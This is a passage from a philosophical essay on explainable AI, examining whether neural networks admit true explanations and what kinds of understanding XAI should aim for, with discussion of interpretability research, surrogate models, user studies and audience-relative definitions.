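| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A customer who sees only applications and decisions can't tell which network the lender uses, however many they see, but the lender can open the file and look. Non-identifiability limits what anyone can infer about parameters from data, and a developer who has the parameters doesn't need to infer them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the opposite premise to Páez's. It assumes that researchers know a network's weights and architecture exactly, can compute its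 output for any input, and can alter it at any point while it runs, but don't understand how the weights and architecture produce its behaviour.

Secrecy can still prevent the people whom a model affects from checking an explanation, but a court or regulator could remove that obstacle.

Páez is also inconsistent about whether networks behave randomly. He objects to the deductive account on the grounds that the same features need not generate the same predictions, and that repeating "the sampling" might produce a different decision. A few pages later, he objects to the statistical account on the grounds that a trained model doesn't behave stochastically. The second claim is correct for a classifier like the mammogram network, which computes a fixed function of its input.

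The first statement seems to conflate several things. No class of inputs guarantees a correct decision, but a classifier can be deterministic and still get the same scan wrong every time. LIME takes random samples around the case it explains, so its explanations can vary between runs, as Páez himself notes, while the prediction stays the same. Chatbots do give different answers to the same question, because software picks each word at random according to the probabilities the network has computed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign that step to the surrounding system and describe the network itself as a deterministic function.

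Even when the weights are open to inspection, Páez can still say that they make no sense to anyone. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, as when a higher income makes no difference to an applicant with a recent default, and a large network has far too many of these dependencies for people to follow. Erasmus and colleagues accept all of this but describe it as a failure of understanding. Both sides agree that a true low-level description exists and that people can't follow it. They disagree about whether to call it an explanation, which no fact about neural networks could settle.

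### A fifth account gives a different answer

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants that the indefeasibility thesis holds on all four accounts but presents an influential fifth on which it fails. On Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws are the model case because physicists use them to explain planets, projectiles and tides. A set of patterns explains better if it covers more phenomena, contains fewer patterns, and sets stricter limits on what can fill the blanks in each pattern. Explanation therefore comes in degrees, and a larger set of premises makes it worse.

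Prasetya checks the mammogram classifier against each condition. The classifier is strict enough, because its first layer accepts only the numbers for an image's pixels. But it covers a very narrow range of phenomena and needs many premises, since the weight of every node and edge is one. Prasetya calls it gerrymandering to join them all into a single premise with "and". Unless someone finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow, the network has no unifying explanation.

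Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unifying set is still an explanation, just a less impressive one. This is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's reason for his account, which was to exclude arguments like the one about hexed salt. He did so by counting a derivation as an explanation only if it belonged to the set that unifies best. If derivations from second-best sets also count, the hexed salt argument is no longer excluded. Erasmus and Brunet can accept this, since they already count bad explanations as explanations, but a unificationist has less reason to.

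Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unification is a property of theories and that AI research has achieved some. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, is part of the analysis of many different systems. The mammogram network's 18-layer design also works for sorting photographs into more than 1,000 categories, and researchers can approximate many kinds of networks with decision trees. This is a fair point about the science of building and studying networks, but it doesn't supply a short derivation of why the network classified one woman's scan as "dense". Erasmus and Brunet claim only "a modicum of unification" for such methods.

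Both sides conclude that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are. This is sensible, but it weakens the original proposal. Philosophy of science offers at least five definitions of explanation, and they disagree about neural networks. An XAI researcher who borrows from it still has to choose a definition, and the definitions themselves don't provide a reason for choosing one over another.

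### Explanations without laws of nature

On James Woodward's interventionist account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if someone had changed the things it depends on. The counterfactual for the refused applicant has this form. Woodward's account requires neither laws nor physical marks. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues passed over an account that suits machine learning much better, and lists several XAI researchers who already use it.

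Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's account aside because he asks for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying" than the older kinds, and they don't think such virtues should decide whether something is explainable. They could have ignored that remark and kept the rest. There is one right answer to whether the lender would have approved this applicant with a high income and no recent default, regardless of who asks or how satisfying they find the answer. The same is true of a network with eleven million weights, and anyone with access can easily check the answer by changing the input and running the network again. So the core of Woodward's account is compatible with the thesis that complexity doesn't reduce explainability.

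A theory that explains a network's output by how it would differ if the input changed leaves open which changes to consider. A researcher who alters a few pixels of a mammogram may get an image that no scanner would produce, and it is hard to say what a doctor can learn from the network's response to it.

Other explanations don't mention causes. Nobody in eighteenth-century Königsberg could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, because all four parts of the city had an odd number of bridges, and such a walk is possible only if at most two parts do. This explanation is mathematical and doesn't depend on anything about the walker. Páez refers to work by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman on why explanations of machine learning models, which are mathematical objects, must also be non-causal.

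These two approaches may explain different things. Arithmetic explains why the lender's function gives 0 for the input (0, 0). The stored weights and the applicant's data are causes of the refusal that the lender's computer issued last Tuesday, since changing either could have led to a different decision. Both explanations are true and neither relies on a law of nature, so Páez's objections to Hempel and Salmon don't show that true explanations of networks are impossible.

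### What researchers have found inside networks

Páez concludes that the true description of a network exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects". This is false of the weights, which people can inspect, though nobody can do much with eleven million of them. A more interesting question is whether there are true explanations that people can also follow, and mechanistic interpretability provides some evidence that there are.

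Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the explanations that this research seeks by four properties. They are model-level, meaning they concern the network and not the software around it. They are ontic, meaning they refer to things that really exist and not to convenient fictions. They are causal-mechanistic, meaning they trace the process step by step without gaps, and they are falsifiable.

They also distinguish two standards for judging whether such an explanation is right. Behavioural faithfulness only requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations (the numbers its units produce on the way to an output) at each layer. In the loan example, the one-unit formula is behaviourally faithful to the two-unit network because their outputs agree for every applicant, but it isn't explanatorily faithful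 because it contains nothing that corresponds to u and v.

This gives at least one branch of XAI a stated goal and a test for it, and a related theory called causal abstraction makes the idea of matching causal steps more precise. However, the goal depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They also acknowledge that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person asking for it, and that explaining a network may not explain a larger system that combines it with tools or other networks.

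In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tried to produce explanations of roughly this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Single neurons, the model's individual units, often seem to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million "features" stand in for the neurons. Few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a word or a place. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output, pruned it to the most important parts, and grouped similar features by hand.

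In one case, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model reaches the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. To test this, they suppressed the features for Dallas in the original model. The features for Texas also weakened, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model output "Sacramento".

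The two-unit loan network shows why such tests are informative. For an applicant with a high income and a recent default, u and v are both 1, so the output is 0. If a researcher switches off v, the output becomes 1 and the lender approves. An explanation that mentions v predicts this change, while the one-unit formula makes no prediction about it. Similarly, the Sacramento result would be hard to account for if the model had merely memorised that "Austin" follows a sentence about Dallas. The result supports the claim that the Texas features contribute to the answer, which is both true of the network and easy to understand.

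But claims like this cover only a small part of the model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This isn't strictly a measured success rate, since they judged what was satisfying. They published examples that had worked, and they say that even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original's activations exactly, so they add error terms that nobody can interpret. They also don't explain the attention layers, which move information between words. These explanations are therefore unfinished by the standard of the new mechanists, who require explanations without gaps.

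### Single neurons

A replacement model would be unnecessary if single neurons were interpretable, and there is some evidence that they might be. Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activity so that few features are active at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues show that the model's own neurons are just as sparse, and they use those neurons to trace how the model computes its outputs.

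Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the resulting halves have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model with weaker tools.

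Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what one counts as a single job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that is one job with offshoots or three jobs is partly a matter of taste.

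In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Meta Llama model makes the same contribution for two unrelated inputs. It promotes the word "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

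If these findings hold up, many of a network's actual parts have functions that people can describe, which removes one reason for thinking that true explanations must be unreadable. An explanation of an output must also cover how the parts work together, and here the results are less encouraging. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model at each step. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small share of the neurons. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

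*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of conventional models tested, the larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the largest about 286,000. The reply doesn't yet test the claim that 90% have one main job.

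Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand such mechanisms completely, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now gives more of its effort to near-term safety work. Suppose someone finished the original project for the largest Gemma model and gave each of those 286,000 neurons a short, accurate label. The labels would form a true account of how the model chose a single token, and Erasmus and colleagues could rightly call it an explanation, but reading the labels at one per second would take more than three days.

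## Understanding as the goal

A list of 286,000 accurate labels could explain a model's output without helping anyone understand it. Anyone who thinks explainable AI (XAI) aims at understanding therefore has to say what people need besides, or instead of, a true explanation. Páez takes three kinds of understanding from philosophy and psychology and argues that XAI should aim for one of them.

### Three kinds of understanding

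Understanding-why is about a single fact, such as the lender's refusal of one applicant. Objectual understanding is about a whole system or body of knowledge, such as the lender's model or the New York subway. It means grasping how the parts depend on each other. Functional understanding is about what something is for. In an example that Páez takes from psychology, a person can understand that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her up, without knowing that the beep starts when a circuit connects the buzzer to a power source. Someone who knows about the circuit has mechanistic understanding too.

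Páez thinks the understanding-why that comes from explaining a decision differs only in scale from the objectual understanding that comes from making the model readable. He takes his argument from the philosopher Stephen Grimm. People who understand global warming can answer what-if questions about it only because they know something about how the atmosphere works in general. Similarly, an applicant who understands the refusal can say what a higher income would have changed, and this requires knowing how the model combines income with default history. To understand one decision, a person therefore has to understand at least the part of the model that bears on it.

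This view faces an apparent obstacle. Almost all epistemologists treat understanding-why as factive, meaning that nobody can understand why something happened through a false explanation, but many of them allow some falsehoods in objectual understanding. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a homeowner who believes that vandals burned down the house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The homeowner clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that engineers who use it can't understand why bridges collapse.

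The bridge example supports less than Páez needs. The engineer's background theory is false, but her conclusion about the bridge still has to be true. If a bolt sheared and she blames the wind, she is in the same position as the homeowner. So understanding-why may be compatible with false theories and approximations, but the example gives no reason to think it is compatible with false statements about what caused the outcome. An explanation of a lender's model would contain the same kind of error if it attributed a refusal to the applicant's age when the model doesn't use age.

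Páez thinks functional understanding is insufficient. He associates it with methods that only study how outputs vary with inputs, such as LIME, and thinks that aiming for it partly gives up on explaining why a model does what it does. Users end up trusting the model like a reliable oracle, which is dangerous if new cases differ from the training data, because past patterns may no longer hold. He adds that designers tend to tailor such explanations to what users expect, and that courts can't assign blame for a harmful decision if they know only how accurate the model used to be. He makes an exception for uses like film recommendations, where mistakes do so little harm that looking for mechanisms isn't worth the effort.

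But knowing what a clock is for is quite different from knowing how a model's outputs vary with its inputs. Someone who knows that a higher income alone would not have reversed the refusal knows more than the model's purpose and past accuracy. Páez also objects that people who tinker with inputs can only generalise from a few trials, whereas real counterfactual reasoning relies on knowledge of how the model works. Someone who has tried three inputs may guess wrong about a fourth, but that is because they have tried too few. The lender's model has only four possible applicants, and anyone who tried them all would know every decision it can make.

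### Maps that are true enough

Páez wants people to have objectual understanding, but he doesn't think true descriptions of an opaque model can provide it. He recommends surrogate models instead, and compares them to subway maps. A subway map misrepresents the distances between stations and the exact location of the tunnels, which makes it easier to read, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections.

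The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough". A model may be true enough because it is approximately true, is false only in irrelevant respects, or fails only in cases its users don't care about. It also has to be true enough for some purpose. A subway map, for example, is accurate enough for changing trains but not for deciding where to dig foundations.

Páez drops factivity partly because he thinks nobody can meet it for an opaque model. This is doubtful, since researchers have found some true and readable statements about what happens inside networks. His better reason is that scientists routinely rely on false but useful models. Even if every weight in a network had an accurate label, people might still want a surrogate model, just as passengers with a perfect survey of the tunnels would still want a transit map.

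Páez says a surrogate should fit the original well, come with clear information about its limitations, and be comprehensible to its intended users. These conditions can conflict. The surrogate "approve if income is high" would be safe to use with a warning that it fails for applicants with a recent default, but the surrogate and the warning together are the full rule. For a large model, the list of exceptions could be longer than anyone would read.

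### Understanding as an ability

In his later paper, Páez argues that people show they understand a model by using what they know successfully. He draws on several philosophers of science, including Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, people understand something if they can correctly infer what would have happened under other conditions and how to bring about a change they want. Páez adds that being able to fix a system, improve it, profit from it or game it can also be a sign of understanding.

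On this view, a feeling of insight is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Ylikoski points out that we judge people's understanding by how well they perform, without needing to guess what is in their heads. Researchers can test performance, which meets the requirement in Páez's argument about the missing goal.

The questions in such a test must be new to the person answering them. An applicant could memorise the lender's four decisions and answer every what-if question without noticing that approval requires both a high income and a clean record. Nobody could memorise the decisions of a model with millions of possible inputs, so people who answer correctly about cases they have never seen must have learned some pattern.

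Kuorikoski and Ylikoski keep factivity because they take incorrect what-if inferences to show a lack of understanding. Páez thinks factivity is hard to preserve because many counterfactual statements are impossible to verify. His point is reasonable for the climate but weak for most trained classifiers, because anyone with access can change the input and run the model again. So even if a surrogate misdescribes the model, researchers can still require the what-if answers people derive from it to be true.

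Páez also changes his view of functional understanding, or at least how he describes it. He now says that a surrogate is a tool that resembles its target functionally, in the ways its users care about, and that they understand it if they can manipulate its features to get the result they want. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint that functional approaches leave the black box untouched, because a surrogate trained to match a model's outputs also leaves it untouched. For example, the rule "approve if income is high and there is no recent default" fits both of the loan networks described earlier, so someone who has mastered it can't say what would happen if an engineer switched off a hidden unit.

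Páez could reply that he now uses "functional" to mean "similar enough for a given purpose" rather than "ignoring the mechanism". But he would still have to decide whether understanding a model requires knowing its mechanism. If it does, surrogates of this kind can't provide understanding. If people only need to grasp the pattern in a model's decisions, surrogates can provide understanding, but so might a well-chosen set of counterfactuals. His complaint about local methods would then be that they cover too few cases, a claim researchers can test. I expect the ability account to favour this less demanding view, since a patient or a loan applicant rarely needs to predict what happens when someone edits the network.

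His main example of a surrogate, a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, isn't really one, because it makes its own predictions and doesn't stand in for another model. The list performed about as well as support vector machines, a less readable type of model. One of its four designers, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, wants people to use readable models so that they don't need surrogates.

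### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that was completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal the original. People could then use the explanation alone, and the original would have been interpretable all along. An explanation of a black box must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If a surrogate model used as an explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users who can't tell which ones are wrong have no reason to trust any of them.

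Rudin would object to a surrogate's explanations even if its predictions agreed almost perfectly with the original model's. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the available data, a surrogate could predict fairly accurately from race alone. The resulting explanation, that the model predicts a man's arrest because he is black, would be false. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it used its own linear model, which included race, to conclude that a commercial tool called COMPAS depended on race. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions".

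Her argument works against surrogates meant to replace a whole model, but not against every post-hoc explanation. An explanation can leave things out without getting anything wrong. For example, "The lender would have approved you with a high income and no recent default" is true even though it doesn't copy the lender's model. A short formula can also match a complicated network on every input, in which case the network is unnecessary but the formula is still correct.

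Rudin's practical advice is more convincing than her slogan. She reports that a model with three short rules, based mainly on age and past offences, predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. There is little point in approximating an unreadable model when a readable one is just as accurate.

### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates are partly wrong but argues that they can still provide understanding. Like Páez, he treats understanding as the main goal. He defines a model as interpretable for a person if that person can understand it well enough, and as explainable to them if it comes with a method whose output puts them in a position to understand why the model made its decision.

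Unlike Páez, Fleisher also defines "explanation". For him, an explanation is information about the causal patterns relevant to an outcome. A person understands the outcome if they accept this information and can use it. He presents this as sufficient for understanding and leaves open whether there are other ways to understand something.

Fleisher argues against what he calls the rationalisation objection. Surrogates compute a different function from the original model, and their outputs don't always match the original's. Critics such as Rudin infer that surrogates provide no significant understanding. Fleisher rejects this inference because it would also rule out much of science. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed unsuccessful hunters with a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population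 is infinite. These models are false, but people still learn something about gases and bats from them.

He identifies three benefits of such falsehoods, which he also treats as signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation rather than a mere mistake:

- They make the model simple enough to understand.
- They flag what makes no difference, for example by setting the effect of molecular interactions to zero.
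- They focus attention on one causal pattern by removing others.

According to Fleisher, LIME has all three. It builds a simple linear model, gives no weight to unimportant features, and focuses on small changes to the case being explained.

But so does the bad surrogate "approve if income is high". It is simple, gives no weight to the default, and focuses on income, yet it would lead the refused applicant to a second refusal. Fleisher concedes that a simple false model is trivial to build, and says that the signs count only alongside other evidence, such as accurate predictions. But then we are judging the surrogate mostly by that other evidence.

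Flagging is especially risky when the audience knows little about the subject. A physicist who sees molecular interactions set to zero knows that real molecules interact and recognises the simplification, but an applicant who reads that income had an effect of 0 may take it literally.

Fleisher himself requires explanations to be true in some cases. He holds that people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom because of a decision are entitled to the reasons for it, and that a bank fails an applicant if it blames a low income when the decision had another cause. He also admits that existing XAI methods often disagree and that people can manipulate them. He concludes only that there is no objection in principle to explaining black boxes with simpler models, and that seems right.

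### Helpful and misleading simplifications

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the ideal gas law with a Dutch government institute's model of nitrogen pollution to examine what makes one falsehood helpful and another misleading. To save computation, the institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed this simplification because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

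Sullivan applies a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the phenomenon. Physicists can check the gas law against this standard by adding terms for the interactions between molecules. These terms contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature, so physicists can safely ignore them, but they matter at high pressure, where physicists use a different law.

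Adding a third feature to the loan example shows how this would work for a surrogate. Let C be 1 if the applicant has a landline and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender's score is A × B + 0.01 × C, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 1. The surrogate "score = A × B" is false because a landline raises the score, though never by enough to change a decision. A refused applicant who wants to know why can safely use this surrogate. But if the lender also offers lower interest rates to applicants with higher scores, it would mislead an approved applicant who wants a cheaper loan.

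This suggests a way to combine Strevens's standard with the ability account. A false surrogate is helpful if correcting its errors would not change the answers to the what-if questions its users need to ask, and misleading otherwise. Anyone with access to the original model can test this by running that model on the cases those questions describe. They need to know what the questions are, which is why Sullivan makes the purpose of an idealisation part of her framework.

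Sullivan finds that leading feature attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often fail by this standard. In one comparison she cites, the best attribution method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. In another study, researchers manipulated LIME and SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, so that their explanations hid the feature that mattered most. She thinks developers can fix some of these failures.

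People can also draw false conclusions from explanations that meet every recommended standard. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues demonstrated this in a user study and attributed it to people's tendency to overtrust explanations and rely too much on systems that seem transparent. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can arise from the limits of a method or from users' own biases. Under the ability account, both are failures, because a person with false expectations about the model doesn't understand it.

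### Does understanding require an explanation?

Strevens also holds that explanation is an essential part of scientific understanding. Kareem Khalifa goes further and argues that understanding is knowledge of an explanation. Even de Regt, who supplies much of the ability account, writes that a student understands global warming only if she grasps the explanatory relation between carbon dioxide and rising temperatures. If these philosophers are right, XAI can't seek understanding instead of explanations, because understanding requires explanations.

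Páez takes a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the computer scientist who wrote about interpretability). Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the night sky. A person who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may understand why without being able to put it into words. People gain similar tacit knowledge of causes by pulling levers and pressing buttons to see what happens.

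Khalifa could reply that the orrery displays an explanation, which the viewer has grasped without words. Páez grants that someone could state this tacit knowledge as an explicit causal explanation. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "explanation", which Páez reserves for the kinds that philosophers of science have traditionally discussed. The disagreement about surrogates seems similar. When a false surrogate leads people to correct what-if answers, those answers are true statements about the model, and a defender of explanation could say that they are the explanation.

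The two accounts still differ in cases of pure skill. A radiologist who has worked with a classifier for years might be able to tell which scans it will get wrong without knowing how she does it. She has some understanding of the classifier on the ability account but none on Khalifa's, because she doesn't know any explanation of its mistakes. Her skill would protect her patients, but she couldn't tell a court why the classifier missed a tumour. Páez thinks that courts need to know why a model produced a harmful result, so he too has reason to want more than this skill. An ability to answer what-if questions in words would be closer to what he needs.

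### What people can do after seeing an explanation

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict what an image classifier will do. They showed 14 new images to 64 people with technical backgrounds and asked whether the network would detect a cat or, in half the cases, a horse. For each image, participants could study 12 similar examples along with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the examples had most influenced those results.

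Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, and those without 55.1%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction in 14 images. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, higher than either group, because the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 images.

The heatmaps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants who saw them mostly named things that a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs. These made up 84% of the features they mentioned, compared with 55% in the other group. They were no more confident in their predictions, which was probably appropriate because heatmaps can't highlight general properties such as contrast or lighting, and people who know that legs matter still don't know how much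 they matter in a new picture.

Alqaraawi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which 1,250 lay people were better at estimating the output of a simple model, with two features instead of eight and visible weights. But the models were linear, so estimating their output took only a little arithmetic, and the result may not carry over to neural networks.

Páez also relies on an experiment in which 45 people in the Netherlands learned about an imaginary system that advised a diabetic patient to take more or less insulin than usual. They first saw 18 situations, each described by three factors such as temperature and hours of sleep, along with the system's advice. One group also got explanations as rules, another got examples, and the third got no explanation. All the participants then had to predict the advice in 30 new situations and pick out the decisive factor in each.

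The group that saw rules was significantly better at identifying the decisive factor, but neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the system's advice. People who saw rules also felt they understood the system better than people given no explanation did. Across all participants, this feeling had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007). The groups were small, and people without explanations already identified nearly 70% of the decisive factors, when guessing would have identified 33%, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

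Both the rules and the examples were contrastive, meaning that they addressed why the system had advised one dose rather than the other. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves instead of generating them with an XAI method. The experiment therefore can't show that surrogates work better than counterfactuals, although Páez presents the results as a failure of counterfactuals and a partial success for rules without counterfactuals. If anything, the results weaken Páez's case for using rule lists as surrogates, because the rules increased people's sense of understanding without measurably improving their ability to answer what-if questions.

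In a second experiment with 45 other people, the system's advice was wrong a third of the time, and participants had a chance to learn when it was wrong. Those who saw explanations followed the advice more often than those who didn't, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions.

Newer work also gives reasons to distinguish between feeling that one understands and demonstrating that one does. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) concerns perceived understanding and perceived trust, and cites an earlier study in which people with and without a background in AI trusted explanations that contained numbers more than they should have. It also cites a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance on average, though the effect seems to depend on the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise.

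Questionnaires can sometimes be a useful guide to performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposed one whose results correlated with how well people and AI agents worked together. But researchers can only establish such a correlation by measuring performance as well.

### One test or many

The ability account gives XAI many tests of understanding. Páez accepts this and writes that there is no single benchmark, because criteria for understanding depend on the context. In every test, though, the model's behavior determines which answers are right, so an explanation can't pass just because people like it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes how designers who consider only the model or only its users produce either faithful explanations that nobody can use or readable stories with little connection to what the model did.

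People can also pass one test and fail another, as the rules about insulin showed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that user studies typically measure task performance, whether people know when to trust the model, or self-reported understanding and trust. It cites a survey that found results were often inconsistent across such measures. A researcher who claims that an explanation "improves understanding" is therefore being vague unless they name the ability it improves. In this sense, Páez's goal becomes well defined only once someone has chosen what people should be able to do.

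A doctor who has to decide when to overrule a classifier might benefit most from being able to predict its mistakes. The participants in the heatmap study were bad at this. They correctly predicted the network's response in 79.4% of the images where it rightly detected the animal, but in only 46.9% of those where it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare these cases, and they included no images where the network correctly reported no animal. Still, an average score would have hidden how poorly participants did in the cases where a doctor most needs to understand the model.

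## Definitions that depend on who asks and why

A doctor who may have to overrule a classifier and an applicant who wants to try again for a loan need different explanations. Many researchers have therefore proposed role-relative definitions, on which a system is explainable only to a given audience for a given purpose. These definitions are the main reply to Páez. If the reply works, explainable AI (XAI) seems to lack a well-defined goal only because people state the goal without naming the audience and purpose. Once they name both, there is an outcome to aim for and usually some way to test for it.

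### Adding an audience

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin with the dictionary definition of an explanation, roughly the details or reasons that make something clear to someone. They point out that the audience determines which details help and whether the result is clear. They therefore define an AI system as explainable to a given audience if it gives details or reasons that make the way it works "clear or easy to understand".

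This definition doesn't include a test of whether the audience has understood. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit that understanding is hard to measure objectively, and they suggest measuring how much a method simplifies the model, for example by counting parameters. But the number of parameters is the same for every audience, so this measure ignores the audience they have just added to the definition. The definition also doesn't mention purpose, even though they criticise DARPA's description of XAI for mentioning only understanding and trust and leaving out aims such as fairness.

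Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, also make explainability depend on the audience. They define it as a process in which people use their background knowledge to reason about transparent information on a system, in a particular context, and come to understand it. They would judge a method by whether the chosen audience understands. By this standard, a very large decision tree is transparent but may not be explainable.

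### Six roles and four kinds of question

A definition with a blank for the audience is more useful if it comes with a list of likely audiences. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches these roles to kinds of question. He takes the questions from David Marr, a scientist who studied vision and who thought that explaining an information-processing system means saying what it does, why it does it, how it does it and where in the physical machinery this happens. Both papers use a lender as an example:

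| Role | In the loan example | What they want | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | The model's owners and developers | To improve the system | How? |
| Operators | Staff who enter an applicant's data | To enter the right data and pass on useful results | What? |
| Executors | Senior staff who decide on loans | To make good decisions | Why? |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To challenge or change the decision | Why? |
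| Data-subjects | Past applicants whose data trained the model | To control how others use their data | Why? |
| Examiners | Regulators | To check that the system is lawful and safe | Why? |

Answering a what-question means giving the function f that takes inputs to outputs, such as a risk score of 0.794 for a certain income, date of birth and address. Answering a why-question, in the sense used here, means identifying the regularity in the world, f′, that this function tracks. Zednik illustrates the difference with an old and probably untrue story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks all had sunny weather and those of enemy tanks had clouds, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Someone could know its output for every photograph, which answers the what-question, and still not know that it was responding to clouds, which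 an officer deciding whether to fire would need to know.

There is some evidence that people in different positions need different explanations. Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021), in *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, studied an AI system for COVID-19 X-rays and found that explanation needs differed among its developers, medical experts, decision makers and wider audience.

Zednik's matching seems too strict in places. He thinks applicants should ask why a model behaves as it does, not how it calculates, partly because they own their personal data but the lender owns the calculation. But people may need information they don't own. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, separates what people want explained from the facts that explain it. An applicant may care only about the refusal but still need to know something about the model or its training to understand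 the refusal. An applicant may also want to object that the lender used an unreadable model when a readable one would have been just as accurate, and would then need to know what kind of model it was.

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and Speith (2021) review the aims of the main groups of stakeholders and judge explanations by whether they help to meet those aims. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey written for the construction industry, describes two sides to each aim. The substantial side is whether a system has the property that someone cares about, such as reliability, and the epistemic side is whether that person can tell if the system has it.

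Suppose an explanation shows a construction manager that a tool for assessing safety risks is unreliable, but doesn't improve the tool. If success requires both the manager's knowledge and a better tool, the explanation has only half succeeded, which seems too harsh. The epistemic side is the better standard for an XAI method, because a method that reveals that a system is unreliable has served its purpose.

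### Explanatory pragmatism

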